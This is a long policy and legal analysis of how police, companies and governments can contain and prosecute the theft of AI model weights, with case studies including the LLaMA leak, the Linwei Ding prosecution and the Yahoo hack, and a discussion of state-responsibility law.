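The FBI could undo much of the harm done by the Hive ransomware group by giving victims decryption keys. A stolen model's secrecy can't be restored, so the police have to stop copies from being passed on. Their chances of success depend on how many copies there are. Suppose they have an 80% chance of finding any given copy, and finding one doesn't help them find the next. Their chance of finding every copy is then 80% if there is one, 51% if there are three (0.8^3) and 11% if there are ten. Treating each search as independent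 is a little pessimistic, since a thief's records may lead to several copies at once, but even good records won't help if one copy is in a foreign laboratory.

This also changes what counts as a successful operation. *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, suggests judging takedowns on their severity, scope, signalling value, and longevity and reversibility. A ransomware gang can replace a seized server by renting another, but a thief who loses his only copy of a model has to steal it again to get it back. Quietly seizing one disk could therefore achieve more than an operation on the scale of Cronos.

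If a thief uploads the model to a hosting site or cloud storage, the victim can send the host a hash of the file, and the host can search for identical files. This is quick and doesn't require the victim to hand over the model. But changing a single byte or converting the file to another format gives it a different hash. To catch an altered copy, the host has to compare the model's weights themselves. If the thief encrypted the file before uploading it, the host can't recognise it at all.

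An undercover officer can pose as a buyer, ask a broker to prove he has the model and try to learn where the files are. Police can also make real buyers nervous. In the booter campaign they ran fake sites, and Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* describes the purpose as undermining trust in the market. Fake offers of a stolen model might likewise scare off some customers, though a serious buyer could test an offer by sending the seller questions for the model and comparing the answers with those from the company's public service. After the seizure of RAMP, the security firm Rapid7 saw the forum's users scatter and debate who had been compromised. A thief trying to sell a model after a similar seizure may struggle to find a buyer he trusts, unless a state has already contacted him privately.

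A buyer without AI chips also has to rent them. Cloud companies know who is paying and where the customer connects from, so police can ask them about accounts that share a payment card or an internet address with the thieves. Police need a lead before they ask, because most providers don't inspect what their customers run, and customers with confidential work have good reason to prefer that. Police will learn little this way if the buyer is a state laboratory with its own machines.

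The police also make a new copy of the model when they copy a seized disk as evidence, and each foreign partner that copies the disk makes another. The victim should agree beforehand with the police and any foreign partners on who may hold the files, how to encrypt them and when to destroy them. The seized server's logs may be more useful to investigators than the weights, because the logs can show who downloaded the files.

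### The LLaMA leak

The best-known attempt to recall a leaked model took place in 2023. On 24 February, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link for all four models, roughly 220 GB in total, on the message board 4chan.

The download used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system without a central server. Users download a file in pieces and pass those pieces on to others, so deleting the link from one website does not remove the copies people already have. One person proposed adding the link to Meta's own page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

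Meta sent removal notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that protects hosts from damages for their users' copyright infringement if they promptly remove material after a valid notice. GitHub took down a project that offered a script for downloading the weights, and Hugging Face removed copies from its site. The notices worked where a company controlled the page or file, but no company controlled the copies on BitTorrent. By 10 March a programmer had published software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on an ordinary laptop. Converted copies stayed available on Hugging Face for months, and in July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

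Copyright is also a weak basis for such notices. US copyright protects human authorship, and it is doubtful whether numbers produced by automated training qualify. The uploader can also send a counter-notice, and the host then normally restores the material in 10 to 14 working days unless the owner sues. Trade secret law may suit stolen weights better, and in extraordinary circumstances it lets a US court order a seizure without first warning the holder. But weights that have spread widely online may no longer count as a trade secret.

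The LLaMA leak is a somewhat unfair test of removal notices. Many researchers had the weights legitimately, few people feared prosecution for downloading them, and Meta soon released its next model for free. Hosts would probably work harder to remove a dangerous model that a gang had stolen, and fewer people could run one that needed a terabyte of memory. Still, notices could not have removed every copy of LLaMA once thousands of people had it, and there is little reason to expect them to do so for a stolen model that had spread as widely.

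Police have a better chance of stopping the spread in the first hours. When a thief starts sharing a file on BitTorrent, he is the only source, so nobody else can have the whole file until he has uploaded every piece at least once. Uploading a one-terabyte model at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours (8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^8 bits per second = 80,000 seconds). If his internet provider cuts him off after ten hours, the downloaders together hold less than half the model. But if he uses a rented server that uploads ten times as fast, he would finish in just over two hours. The victim therefore needs emergency contacts for hosts and internet providers before a theft, since there will be no time to look for them afterwards.

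### Watching the thieves or seizing the servers

Investigators with hidden access have to decide how long to watch. In the Hive case, waiting was worthwhile because every new key helped a victim. It worked less well in an earlier case against the gang REvil, which locked the files of up to 1,500 businesses in July 2021 through the software company Kaseya. The FBI obtained a key from the gang's servers but withheld it from the victims for almost three weeks while it planned a takedown. The takedown never happened because REvil's sites went offline before the FBI could act.

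With a stolen model, watching the servers doesn't repair any of the damage, and each day gives the thieves another chance to make a copy that the police don't see. If that chance is 3% a day, the probability that a copy has escaped is 19% after a week, 35% after two weeks, 60% after a month (1 − 0.97^30) and over 99% after six months, the length of the Hive operation. The 3% is a guess, but even at 0.5% a day the probability reaches about 60% over six months.

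Waiting can still be right if the thieves have already passed copies on. Seizing one server would then warn them without containing the model, and a few more days of reading their messages might identify the buyer. The case for immediate seizure is strongest when the police know of only one copy and can reach it. Police may also be able to limit further copying while they wait. A hosting firm can slow a server's outgoing traffic so that a terabyte would take weeks to transfer, and investigators can keep reading the messages while they prepare the seizure. The thieves may notice the slow connection, but they will probably blame the hosting firm first.

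The company and the police may disagree about when to act, because the company wants its model contained while the police may want evidence that will stand up in court or lead to a sponsor. They should agree in advance which sign, such as a buyer asking for the files, will trigger an immediate seizure.

### Private companies and letters of marque

Companies already take part in takedowns without breaking into anyone's machines, by sharing intelligence, closing accounts on their own services and asking courts for control of hostile domains. In October 2024, for example, Microsoft and the US Department of Justice seized 107 domains that hackers linked to Russian intelligence had used, as Hakmeh and colleagues recount. A victim that breaks into the thieves' server to delete the stolen model is "hacking back", which US law has long barred private companies from doing, according to Cooley's *New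 Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026).

The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) created a limited exception on 12 August 2026 by allowing vetted American companies to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups on the US government's behalf. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review each operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The government may require a company to put up a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

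An AI company whose model had been stolen could hire a participating firm and tell it what it knew about the thieves, and the firm could then propose an operation to the government. The permitted operations include destroying information on a target's computers, which would cover deleting stolen weights. A participating firm that ends up on an American's computer must stop at once and report it. Part of the procedure is classified, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the government might approve an operation. If approval takes a week, the thieves may already have sold the model.

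*Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) notes that the press soon called the participants "cyber privateers". Historical privateers were private shipowners with a letter of marque, a government licence to capture enemy ships and, once a court approved, keep the proceeds. The US Constitution lets Congress issue such letters. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in August 2025 would revive them against foreign cybercriminals by letting the president commission private parties to seize the criminals and their property. The August memorandum is much more limited. It has companies act under the government's own legal powers and promises them no share of what they seize.

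Supporters argue that the private sector has skills and speed that the government lacks. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* points out that some companies have intelligence comparable to a state's and already want to do more. It also cites as a benefit the opening for small specialist firms, which the government's usual contracting tends to shut out. The argument has some force for a stolen model, because the engineers best able to recognise the files work for AI companies.

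CSIS also warns that companies could disrupt an American or allied intelligence operation against the same gang, and notes that they worry about lawsuits and revenge on their staff. The fear of revenge has some basis, since Phipps and Nurse (2026), in *Inside ransomware groups*, found a tendency to retaliate in all three of the gangs they studied. American approval also doesn't protect employees from prosecution abroad. In Britain, RUSI's *Deputising UK Counter-Cybercrime Operations* warns that a similar scheme would need strict controls to avoid legitimising the reckless methods of states such as Russia and China.

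Letting privateers keep what they capture as payment would be a particular problem with stolen models, because a firm that seized the thieves' server would end up with another company's most valuable secret. Some of the firms best able to do the work may be that company's rivals or suppliers. Any contract should forbid the firm to keep or study the weights, and the government should check that it complies.

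The hardest cases involve gangs with ties to a state. The memorandum's text excludes only groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or work wholly under its direction, although CSIS reads it as forbidding operations against state-associated groups. Officials are to assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that gets passwords and a list of targets from an intelligence officer, and also robs companies on its own account, could therefore still be a target. This rule saves the months it can take to work out who controls a gang, but it also means that an American company could break into a foreign intelligence service's computers, believing they belonged to criminals.

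## Arresting and prosecuting the people involved

Police who arrest a model thief can ask how many copies exist, where they are and who paid for them, information that a seized server may not contain. Suspects facing long sentences often trade such information for shorter ones. Prosecutors therefore have good reason to start with charges they can prove quickly, even if they suspect a state was behind the theft.

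### What US prosecutors must prove

The table lists the main US federal charges and the maximum prison term per count for a first offence. The first two charges come from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | The accused intentionally got into a computer, or a part of one, that was closed to them, and obtained information | 5 years if done for profit |
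| Extortion with stolen data | The accused demanded money and threatened to reveal information obtained by hacking | 5 years |
| Wire fraud | The accused used electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception | 20 years |
| Theft of trade secrets | The accused knowingly took a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would harm the owner | 10 years |
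| Economic espionage | The accused knowingly took a trade secret, and knew or intended that this would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | 15 years |

A hacking charge under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act suits a gang that breaks in from outside, including from abroad, but works less well against an insider. In 2021 the Supreme Court held, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for money, that people do not break the Act merely by misusing information they have permission to see. An engineer whose job gives him access to the weights, and who copies them for a gang, may therefore have a defence. The Act is also a doubtful basis for prosecuting someone who distils a model through ordinary paid accounts, since he has clearly broken only the company's terms of use.

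To prove theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the file secret and that the file has economic value because it is secret. The weights of a leading private model should easily meet the second condition, but the defence can contest the first by arguing that the company's security was inadequate. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that lawyers for Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures, but the jury convicted him.

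Economic espionage is the only charge in the table that requires a link to a foreign state, and the link can be fairly loose. The law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) quotes the statute's definition of an instrumentality, which includes any entity "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government". This would cover the software firm in Country C in the invented chain of sales, because a state laboratory funds and directs it. According to a ruling in Ding's case that Courthouse News reported, prosecutors also do not have to show that a government sponsored or coordinated the theft.

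The thief's knowledge is much harder to prove. The gang in Country A sells to a broker and may never learn that the laboratory in Country D exists, so the intermediaries that hide the buyer also protect the gang from this charge. A gang that copies a model in March and meets a state buyer in June may also have had no state in mind when it copied the model. The June sale could itself be economic espionage, because the statute also covers passing on a secret, but prosecutors would have to charge the sale and prove what the gang knew about the buyer.

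Prosecutors can often get a long sentence without charging economic espionage, since wire fraud has a higher maximum. An economic espionage conviction is valuable mainly because it records a finding that the thief meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign state.

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers hacking, but there is no general crime of stealing a trade secret. The National Security Act 2023 made trade secret theft an offence when a foreign power is involved, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. Prosecutors can prove the foreign link by showing that the thief acted for a foreign power and ought reasonably to have known it, which would help against a gang that chose not to ask who its customer was. EU law requires member states to punish hacking but leaves criminal penalties for trade secret theft to each country. Germany allows up to five years in prison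 if the thief knows that someone will use the secret abroad.

### Linwei Ding and the missing state

The prosecution of Ding is the leading case over stolen AI technology, though he took documents about Google's chips and data centres rather than a model. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, in the spring of 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal cloud account. Over about a year he moved 1,255 documents this way, about 14,000 pages in total. In December 2023 he downloaded them to his own laptop.

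Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 and expanded the case in February 2025. Their evidence of a state link included his application to a Chinese government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. In the application, which the Justice Department quoted, he said his company's product would help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

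The judge, Vince Chhabria, was not convinced that Ding had committed espionage. Ding had finished uploading the files in April 2023, and the evidence of his plans to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. Chhabria said it was "too great a leap" to infer Ding's intent during the uploads from those later contacts. Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned to work with the Chinese government as early as May 2022, and that the December download was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. On 20 August he threw out all seven espionage convictions and upheld the other seven, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In the ruling he called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal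 After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding also received two years of supervised release and was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, although Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google suffered no actual loss (*Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, MLex, 2026). A model thief could make the same argument, because the developer still has its model. US sentencing guidelines let a judge estimate the loss from what a secret cost to develop, which for a leading model would be hundreds of millions of dollars, but Ding's sentence suggests that a judge may not treat the theft so severely.

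Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, which it could do without first persuading a jury. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) describes the network as five Chinese entities.

Prosecutors have proved a state link when the thief left written evidence of it. Walter Liew, a Californian engineer, supplied stolen DuPont technology for making a white pigment to China's state-owned Pangang companies under contracts worth roughly $28 million. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2014. Prosecutors never convicted the companies, which spent years disputing whether the summons had been served properly and whether they had immunity as part of a foreign state. The companies lost on immunity, but the Justice Department dropped the case for good a week into the trial in July 2026. Sidley notes that the department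 gave no explanation.

Prosecutions of companies are slow even when they succeed. In November 2026, a US jury convicted the Chinese technology company Huawei of charges that included stealing trade secrets, almost eight years after prosecutors announced the first charges in the case. Sentencing is set for September 2027, according to *Huawei convicted of money laundering, conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and fraud* (Morales, 2026).

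A gang that receives cryptocurrency from a broker won't have contracts like Liew's. Prosecutors can avoid this problem by charging only the theft, as they did with Peter Williams, an Australian who managed a hacking-tools business for a US defence contractor. Williams sold at least eight secret components to a Russian broker that openly counted the Russian government among its customers. In February 2026 he received more than seven years in prison for trade secret theft, about seven times Ding's sentence. That month the State Department sanctioned the broker, known as Operation Zero, and its Russian owner. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes this as the first use of a US law that authorises sanctions for trade secret theft.

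### Moving evidence and suspects across borders

Police who need records from another country usually ask for them through mutual legal assistance. Their government sends a formal request, and the other government checks it against its own law and obtains a court order if necessary. Requests to the United States took about ten months on average, according to a 2013 estimate by a US presidential review group, and a hosting company may delete its logs in that time.

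The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, offers a partial remedy. Its members, about 80 countries including the United States, must keep a contact point open at all hours. Police can ask another member to preserve data immediately, for at least 60 days, to allow time for a formal request. Britain and the United States have gone further with an agreement, in force since 2022, that lets each country's police order data directly from technology companies in the other. Russia and China belong to neither arrangement.

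Both have signed a newer treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia had championed. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and soon had around 70 signatories, including Britain and the EU but not the United States. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and at the start of 2026 hardly any state had ratified it. It would oblige members to help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime that carries at least four years in prison. Human rights groups fear that governments will use it to pursue critics abroad. Members could refuse requests that threaten their security or other essential interests, so a state that had sponsored a model theft could probably find grounds to refuse.

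Extradition is harder to obtain than evidence. Most treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and many exclude political offences, a category that can include spying. Hacking and fraud are therefore safer grounds for a request than economic espionage. Russia's constitution and Chinese law forbid the extradition of citizens, and neither country has an extradition treaty with the United States. The Budapest and UN conventions both require a member that refuses to extradite its own national to consider prosecuting that person at home, if asked. Russia has occasionally done something similar without such a duty. In January 2022 it arrested 14 alleged members of the REvil gang after an American request, but cooperation collapsed when it invaded Ukraine the next month.

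American prosecutors often wait for a suspect to travel or move to a more cooperative country. Even then the process can be slow. Irish police arrested Oleksii Lytvynenko, a Ukrainian member of the Conti ransomware gang, in July 2023, but he did not reach the United States until October 2025. He was sentenced to four years in prison in September 2026 (Ahmed, 2026, *Ukrainian Conti Ransomware Member Gets 4 Years in US Prison*). Suspects in cooperative countries at least find it hard to avoid arrest. In August 2026, a Canadian pleaded guilty in a US court to a scheme that had hacked and extorted more than 165 organisations.

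The country that makes the arrest may face retaliation. When Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief at America's request in December 2018, China detained two Canadians within days and held them for almost three years. A small country may therefore hesitate to arrest a model thief who lands at its airport, particularly if the thief's government is a major trading partner.

### Yahoo's hackers and the officers who hired them

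In 2014, hackers copied data on at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. In 2017, US prosecutors charged Dmitry Dokuchaev and Igor Sushchin, officers of Russia's security service, the FSB, along with two hackers, Alexsey Belan and Karim Baratov.

According to the indictment, Belan stole Yahoo's user database and gained access to its account management tool. The group used these to forge cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in, so that it could open mailboxes without a password. It looked for the mailboxes of Russian journalists, American officials and employees of financial companies. Belan also used his access for his own profit, searching mailboxes for gift card numbers and taking contacts from at least 30 million accounts to send spam.

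The United States had charged Belan twice before the breach. European police arrested him in 2013, but he escaped to Russia before they could extradite him. American prosecutors alleged that the FSB officers then used him instead of arresting him. Dokuchaev's unit was the FBI's official contact in Moscow for cybercrime, so an American request for help catching Belan could have gone to the people employing him.

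Baratov, who was 22 and lived in Canada, played a smaller part. When a target's email account was with another company, such as Google, Dokuchaev typically paid him about $100 to break into it. Canadian police arrested Baratov in March 2017. He agreed not to fight extradition, pleaded guilty that November, and was sentenced in May 2018 to five years in prison and a fine of all his remaining assets.

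Prosecutors charged the three men in Russia with economic espionage, but they did not bring that charge against Baratov. His lawyers said he did not know he was working for the FSB, and the charges to which he pleaded guilty did not require him to know. If his lawyers were right, he could have told investigators little about the FSB officers. A hacker who steals a model for an anonymous customer may likewise be easy to convict but unable to tell investigators much about the customer.

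None of the other three has faced an American court. Dokuchaev did go to prison in Russia, but for treason, in a separate case.

### Xu Zewei

US prosecutors accuse Xu Zewei, a Chinese national, of hacking for the Ministry of State Security through a company called Shanghai Powerock Network. According to court documents cited by The Washington Times (2026), firms such as Powerock helped hide the Chinese government's involvement. Another contractor, i-Soon, worked similarly.

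The charges cover intrusions between February 2020 and June 2021. Prosecutors say that Xu and others hacked American universities in the first months of the pandemic to steal research on COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and tests. He allegedly told an officer of the ministry's Shanghai bureau that he had compromised the network of a research university in Texas. He then allegedly joined the Hafnium campaign, which exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software. An FBI official said Hafnium had over 60,000 American targets and more than 12,700 victims (Greig, 2026, *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker*).

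A grand jury indicted Xu and another contractor, Zhang Yu, in 2023, but prosecutors kept the indictment sealed until after Xu's arrest. Italian police arrested him on 3 July 2025 in Milan, where he was on holiday. Xu fought extradition, claiming the Americans had the wrong man. Italy handed him over on 25 April 2026, more than six years after the first alleged intrusion, and he appeared in court in Houston two days later. By October the State Department was offering $10 million for information on Zhang's whereabouts. The accusations against both men remain unproven.

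Prosecutors allege a much closer link to a state in Xu's case than in Ding's, including orders from named intelligence agencies and reports back to officers. Yet Nextgov's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state-backed hacker to US* (2026) lists only wire fraud, identity theft and unauthorised access among the charges. A jury could therefore convict Xu without deciding whether China directed him. Such charges are probably the best model for prosecuting a contractor who steals AI weights, because the case can proceed even if the evidence about the sponsor is weak or too secret to use.

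### Whether to indict people who are out of reach

A public indictment can hurt a suspect even if nobody can arrest him. He has to avoid every country that might extradite him, banks may refuse his business, and his photograph may appear on a reward poster. The charges also don't lapse while he hides. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Syrian Hacker Gets Prison Time in US After Over a Decade* that Ahmad Umar Agha, who helped hijack the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013 for a group supporting Syria's government, received 42 months in 2026 after more than a decade on the run. An indictment also gives other governments a detailed account on which to base sanctions or warnings, although its accusations haven't been tested in court.

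Xu would probably have stayed in China and avoided arrest if prosecutors had announced the charges against him in 2023. A sealed indictment preserves the chance of an arrest, but it doesn't deter anyone or warn potential buyers. When a model has been stolen, it makes sense to keep the charges sealed for as long as police have some hope of catching the thief and seizing his copies. Once the model has clearly reached others, publicity is more useful, because cloud companies and potential buyers then know whom to avoid.

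Evidence on whether indictments change behaviour is mixed. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, but none has stood trial. In 2015 China agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and the security firm FireEye reported that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply since mid-2014. The indictment may have contributed, but so may the threat of sanctions and a reorganisation of China's armed forces. By 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. That year the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams argued that the indictments had failed to stop the theft and had publicised American weakness.

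A clearer case is APT41, a group of Chinese hackers who allegedly combined spying with crime for profit. US prosecutors announced charges against five of its alleged members in September 2020. Mandiant later reported that the group had broken into at least six American state governments between May 2021 and February 2022. Hakmeh and colleagues studied Russian proxies and likewise concluded that indictments and sanctions only partly constrained the hackers, who often moved to successor groups or changed methods. The continued attacks show that a government shouldn't count on an indictment to stop a group that a state protects. The charges may still have reduced the groups' activity, since nobody can observe how much they would have done otherwise.

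An indictment may even strengthen that protection. A hacker who can't leave Russia without risking arrest depends more on the Russian authorities, and Belan seems to have become more useful to the FSB after he fled there. Arrested hackers can also be traded in prisoner exchanges. In August 2024, the United States returned to Russia Roman Seleznev, who was serving 27 years for computer crime, and Vladislav Klyushin, who was serving nine for trading on hacked company reports.

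The threat of arrest should be a stronger deterrent for people with something to lose abroad. Intelligence officers rarely take holidays abroad, but contractors may, and an engineer at the lab that receives a stolen model may hope to attend foreign conferences or work for a foreign company. Publicly charging a few such people might make others reluctant to handle stolen models, although no study has tested this on AI researchers.

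### What a trial can reveal

A company whose model was stolen may hesitate to support a prosecution because a trial puts its secrets before a court. US judges can seal exhibits and limit who sees them, but the jurors in Ding's trial still had to work through over 100 Google documents. A trial over stolen weights might expose less. If the thief kept the files unaltered, an expert could show that their hashes match the company's without letting anyone else examine the model. The defence may still want its own expert to check that the files are a working model. The court could allow this on a supervised machine with no network connection. The company would find it harder to hide its security failings, since prosecutors have to prove that its protective measures were reasonable.

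Governments also have secrets to protect. If investigators learned of the theft by reading a foreign officer's messages, using those messages in court would reveal the surveillance to his agency. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, a US judge can review such evidence in private and let prosecutors give the defence an unclassified summary. If the judge decides that a summary would be unfair and the government still won't disclose the original, the judge can dismiss the charge. Prosecutors sometimes drop the case before then. In 2017 they abandoned one against an alleged user of a child abuse website rather than explain how the FBI had hacked his computer.

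The most sensitive evidence in a model theft will usually concern the state sponsor, while logs from the company and its hosts may be enough to convict the thief. Leaving out the economic espionage charge therefore protects intelligence sources and makes a conviction more likely. But the trial then produces no finding about the state, so the government has to make its case against the sponsor outside court.

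## Deciding whether a state is responsible for what the thieves did

Suppose investigators trace a model theft to three employees of a hacking contractor whose main customer is an intelligence agency in Country D. That isn't enough to show that Country D stole the model, because the employees may have picked the target themselves and looked for a buyer afterwards. Whether the law treats the theft as Country D's own act depends mostly on the agency's dealings with the contractor beforehand.

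### Who did it, their ties and the legal finding

Identifying the hackers is largely technical work. Analysts compare malicious code, rented servers and working habits, and security firms give a nickname to each set of intrusions that seems to come from the same people. Firms can use a nickname for years before outsiders learn who the hackers are. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists at least seven names under which analysts had tracked one Chinese contractor, i-Soon.

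Evidence of ties to a state usually comes from sources such as informants, intercepted messages or leaked company files. Government lawyers then have to decide on legal attribution, that is, whether the thieves' conduct counts as the state's own under international law.

A government can also publicly blame another state without making a legal claim, which the British policy institute Chatham House calls political attribution. It may then expel diplomats or impose sanctions on individuals. But *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) points out that the government can't lawfully take countermeasures on that basis alone.

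A criminal conviction doesn't decide whether a state is responsible either. Germany's official position is that findings in national courts may help to show a state's responsibility, but that international law has its own criteria. For example, the US crime of economic espionage can involve any entity that a foreign government "sponsored", but under international law, sponsoring a group doesn't make a state responsible for everything the group does.

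### State bodies and the people they hire

Those criteria appear in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments accept most of them as customary law, which binds states through their general practice. Chen and colleagues, two Chinese and two European lawyers, agree that the rules on attribution have this status and apply to hacking.

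Article 4 makes a state responsible for the acts of its organs, from ministries and armed forces down to the most junior official. A state can't escape responsibility by leaving a body off its official lists. A supposedly private group also counts as an organ if it depends completely on the state and has no real freedom. Under Article 7, a state also answers for officials who disobey orders, provided they act in an official capacity. For example, a state is responsible if a military hacker with orders only to map an AI company's network also uses his unit's tools to copy the weights, but not if he breaks in from home to sell the model for himself.

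Article 5 covers bodies outside the state that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible for the company's use of those powers, but not for its ticket sales. Similarly, a private firm with a legal mandate to defend government networks might qualify while it does that work, but not if it steals AI models for reasons unrelated to it.

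The Commission calls this a narrow category, because national law must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations to assist state intelligence work, but that general duty probably doesn't make every Chinese company a public authority. Chen and colleagues accept that a contract can confer the necessary authority, so a contractor's secret agreement with an intelligence agency could matter a great deal if the victim's government could obtain it.

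Most cases of hired hackers fall under Article 8, which attributes a private group's conduct to a state if the group is in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the particular operation that caused the harm.

The instructions test is the simplest to apply. According to Chen and colleagues, instructions need not be very detailed, but a state isn't responsible for what a hacker does beyond them. If the prosecutors' account of the Yahoo case is right, the break-ins that Russian officers ordered from Karim Baratov are attributable to Russia, but Alexsey Belan's spam business is not, unless the officers were running that too.

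Direction has received less attention from courts. Some scholars take it to mean continuing guidance that stops short of explicit orders, as when an officer discusses each week's progress with a contractor and suggests where to look next. Chen and colleagues also warn that automated systems may obscure the human decisions on which responsibility normally depends. If an AI agent has instructions to collect "anything valuable" from a list of companies and takes model weights, a lawyer would have to decide whether those instructions covered the theft.

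The Commission treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises public authority or the state uses its control of the company to achieve a particular result. In the invented chain of sales, a software firm in Country C buys the stolen model for a laboratory in Country D. If the laboratory told the firm to buy it, the purchase is Country D's act, but that alone doesn't make Country D responsible for the break-in.

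### How much control is enough

The leading case on control concerned guerrillas. In the early 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua argued that this made the United States responsible for the contras' abuses of civilians. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States would be responsible only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place, and that heavy support and general influence over the group did not prove this. Opinio Juris' *Error 404 Responsibility Not Found* notes that even sharing suitable targets for raids was not enough.

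The Court still held the United States responsible for attacks on Nicaraguan ports and oil installations by people US agents had paid and directly instructed. It also ruled that arming and training the contras was itself an unlawful intervention. A state can therefore be responsible for helping a group even if it isn't responsible for what the group then does.

The appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test in 1999. It had to decide whether the war in Bosnia counted as international, because that affected the charges that Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, could face. It asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces. To meet this test, a state must help plan or coordinate a group's activities as well as pay for and equip it, but it needn't have controlled the particular operation at issue.

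Bosnia asked the International Court of Justice to adopt the looser "overall control" test in its genocide case against Serbia. The Court refused in 2007. It accepted that the test might help to classify a war, but held that using it to decide responsibility would make states answer for conduct too far removed from their own. Although Serbia had financed the Bosnian Serb army, the Court did not treat the massacre of more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica as Serbia's act, but it found that Serbia had broken a separate duty to try to prevent genocide.

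| | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| Main decisions | Nicaragua (1986), Bosnian Genocide (2007) | Tadić (1999) |
| What the state must do | Control the particular operation | Support an organised group and help to plan or coordinate its activities |
| Is money alone enough? | No | No |
| Applies to loose groups and individuals? | Yes | No |
| Supporters | International Court of Justice, most legal scholars, Brazil, the Netherlands, Norway | International Committee of the Red Cross, some scholars |

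*Attribution*, published by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, collects governments' views of these rules. In 2021, Brazil said that effective control must be proved and rejected a lower standard based on the difficulty of tracing hackers. The Netherlands says that financing a group is not enough to make a state responsible for its actions. Norway concedes that control may be hard to prove but considers the law clear. Ireland also relies on the International Court of Justice's decisions.

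Other governments take more flexible positions. The United States and Britain both say that a state is responsible for the actions of proxies under its direction or control, but their main statements don't choose between the tests. In 2022 Britain expressly applied this principle to ransomware gangs. Germany requires control over a specific operation or set of operations, but says that the state doesn't need to know or influence every technical detail. This makes the effective control test more realistic for hacking, since an intelligence officer may choose the target and be able to call off the break-in without understanding the software.

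A model theft would probably meet the effective control test if a state officer approved each stage and could stop the hackers from copying or delivering the files. The state would then remain responsible even if the hackers ignored some of his instructions. If he only paid their salaries and lent them an office, the state would not be responsible.

### Adopting an act after the event

Article 11 covers private conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The main example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice found no proof that the militants were acting for Iran when they stormed the building, although Iran had broken its own duty to protect the embassy. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the militants would keep the building and the hostages to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities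 endorsed the policy. The Court held that the occupation and the detention of the hostages were acts of the Iranian state from then on.

A state does not usually become responsible for a theft just by approving of it. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, the state must clearly and unequivocally identify the conduct and accept it as its own. Chatham House gives the example of Vladimir Putin, who said in 2017 that patriotic Russian hackers might theoretically have interfered in American elections. That remark was unlikely to make Russia responsible, but an unequivocal endorsement of the hackers' work as part of a Russian state effort might have done so.

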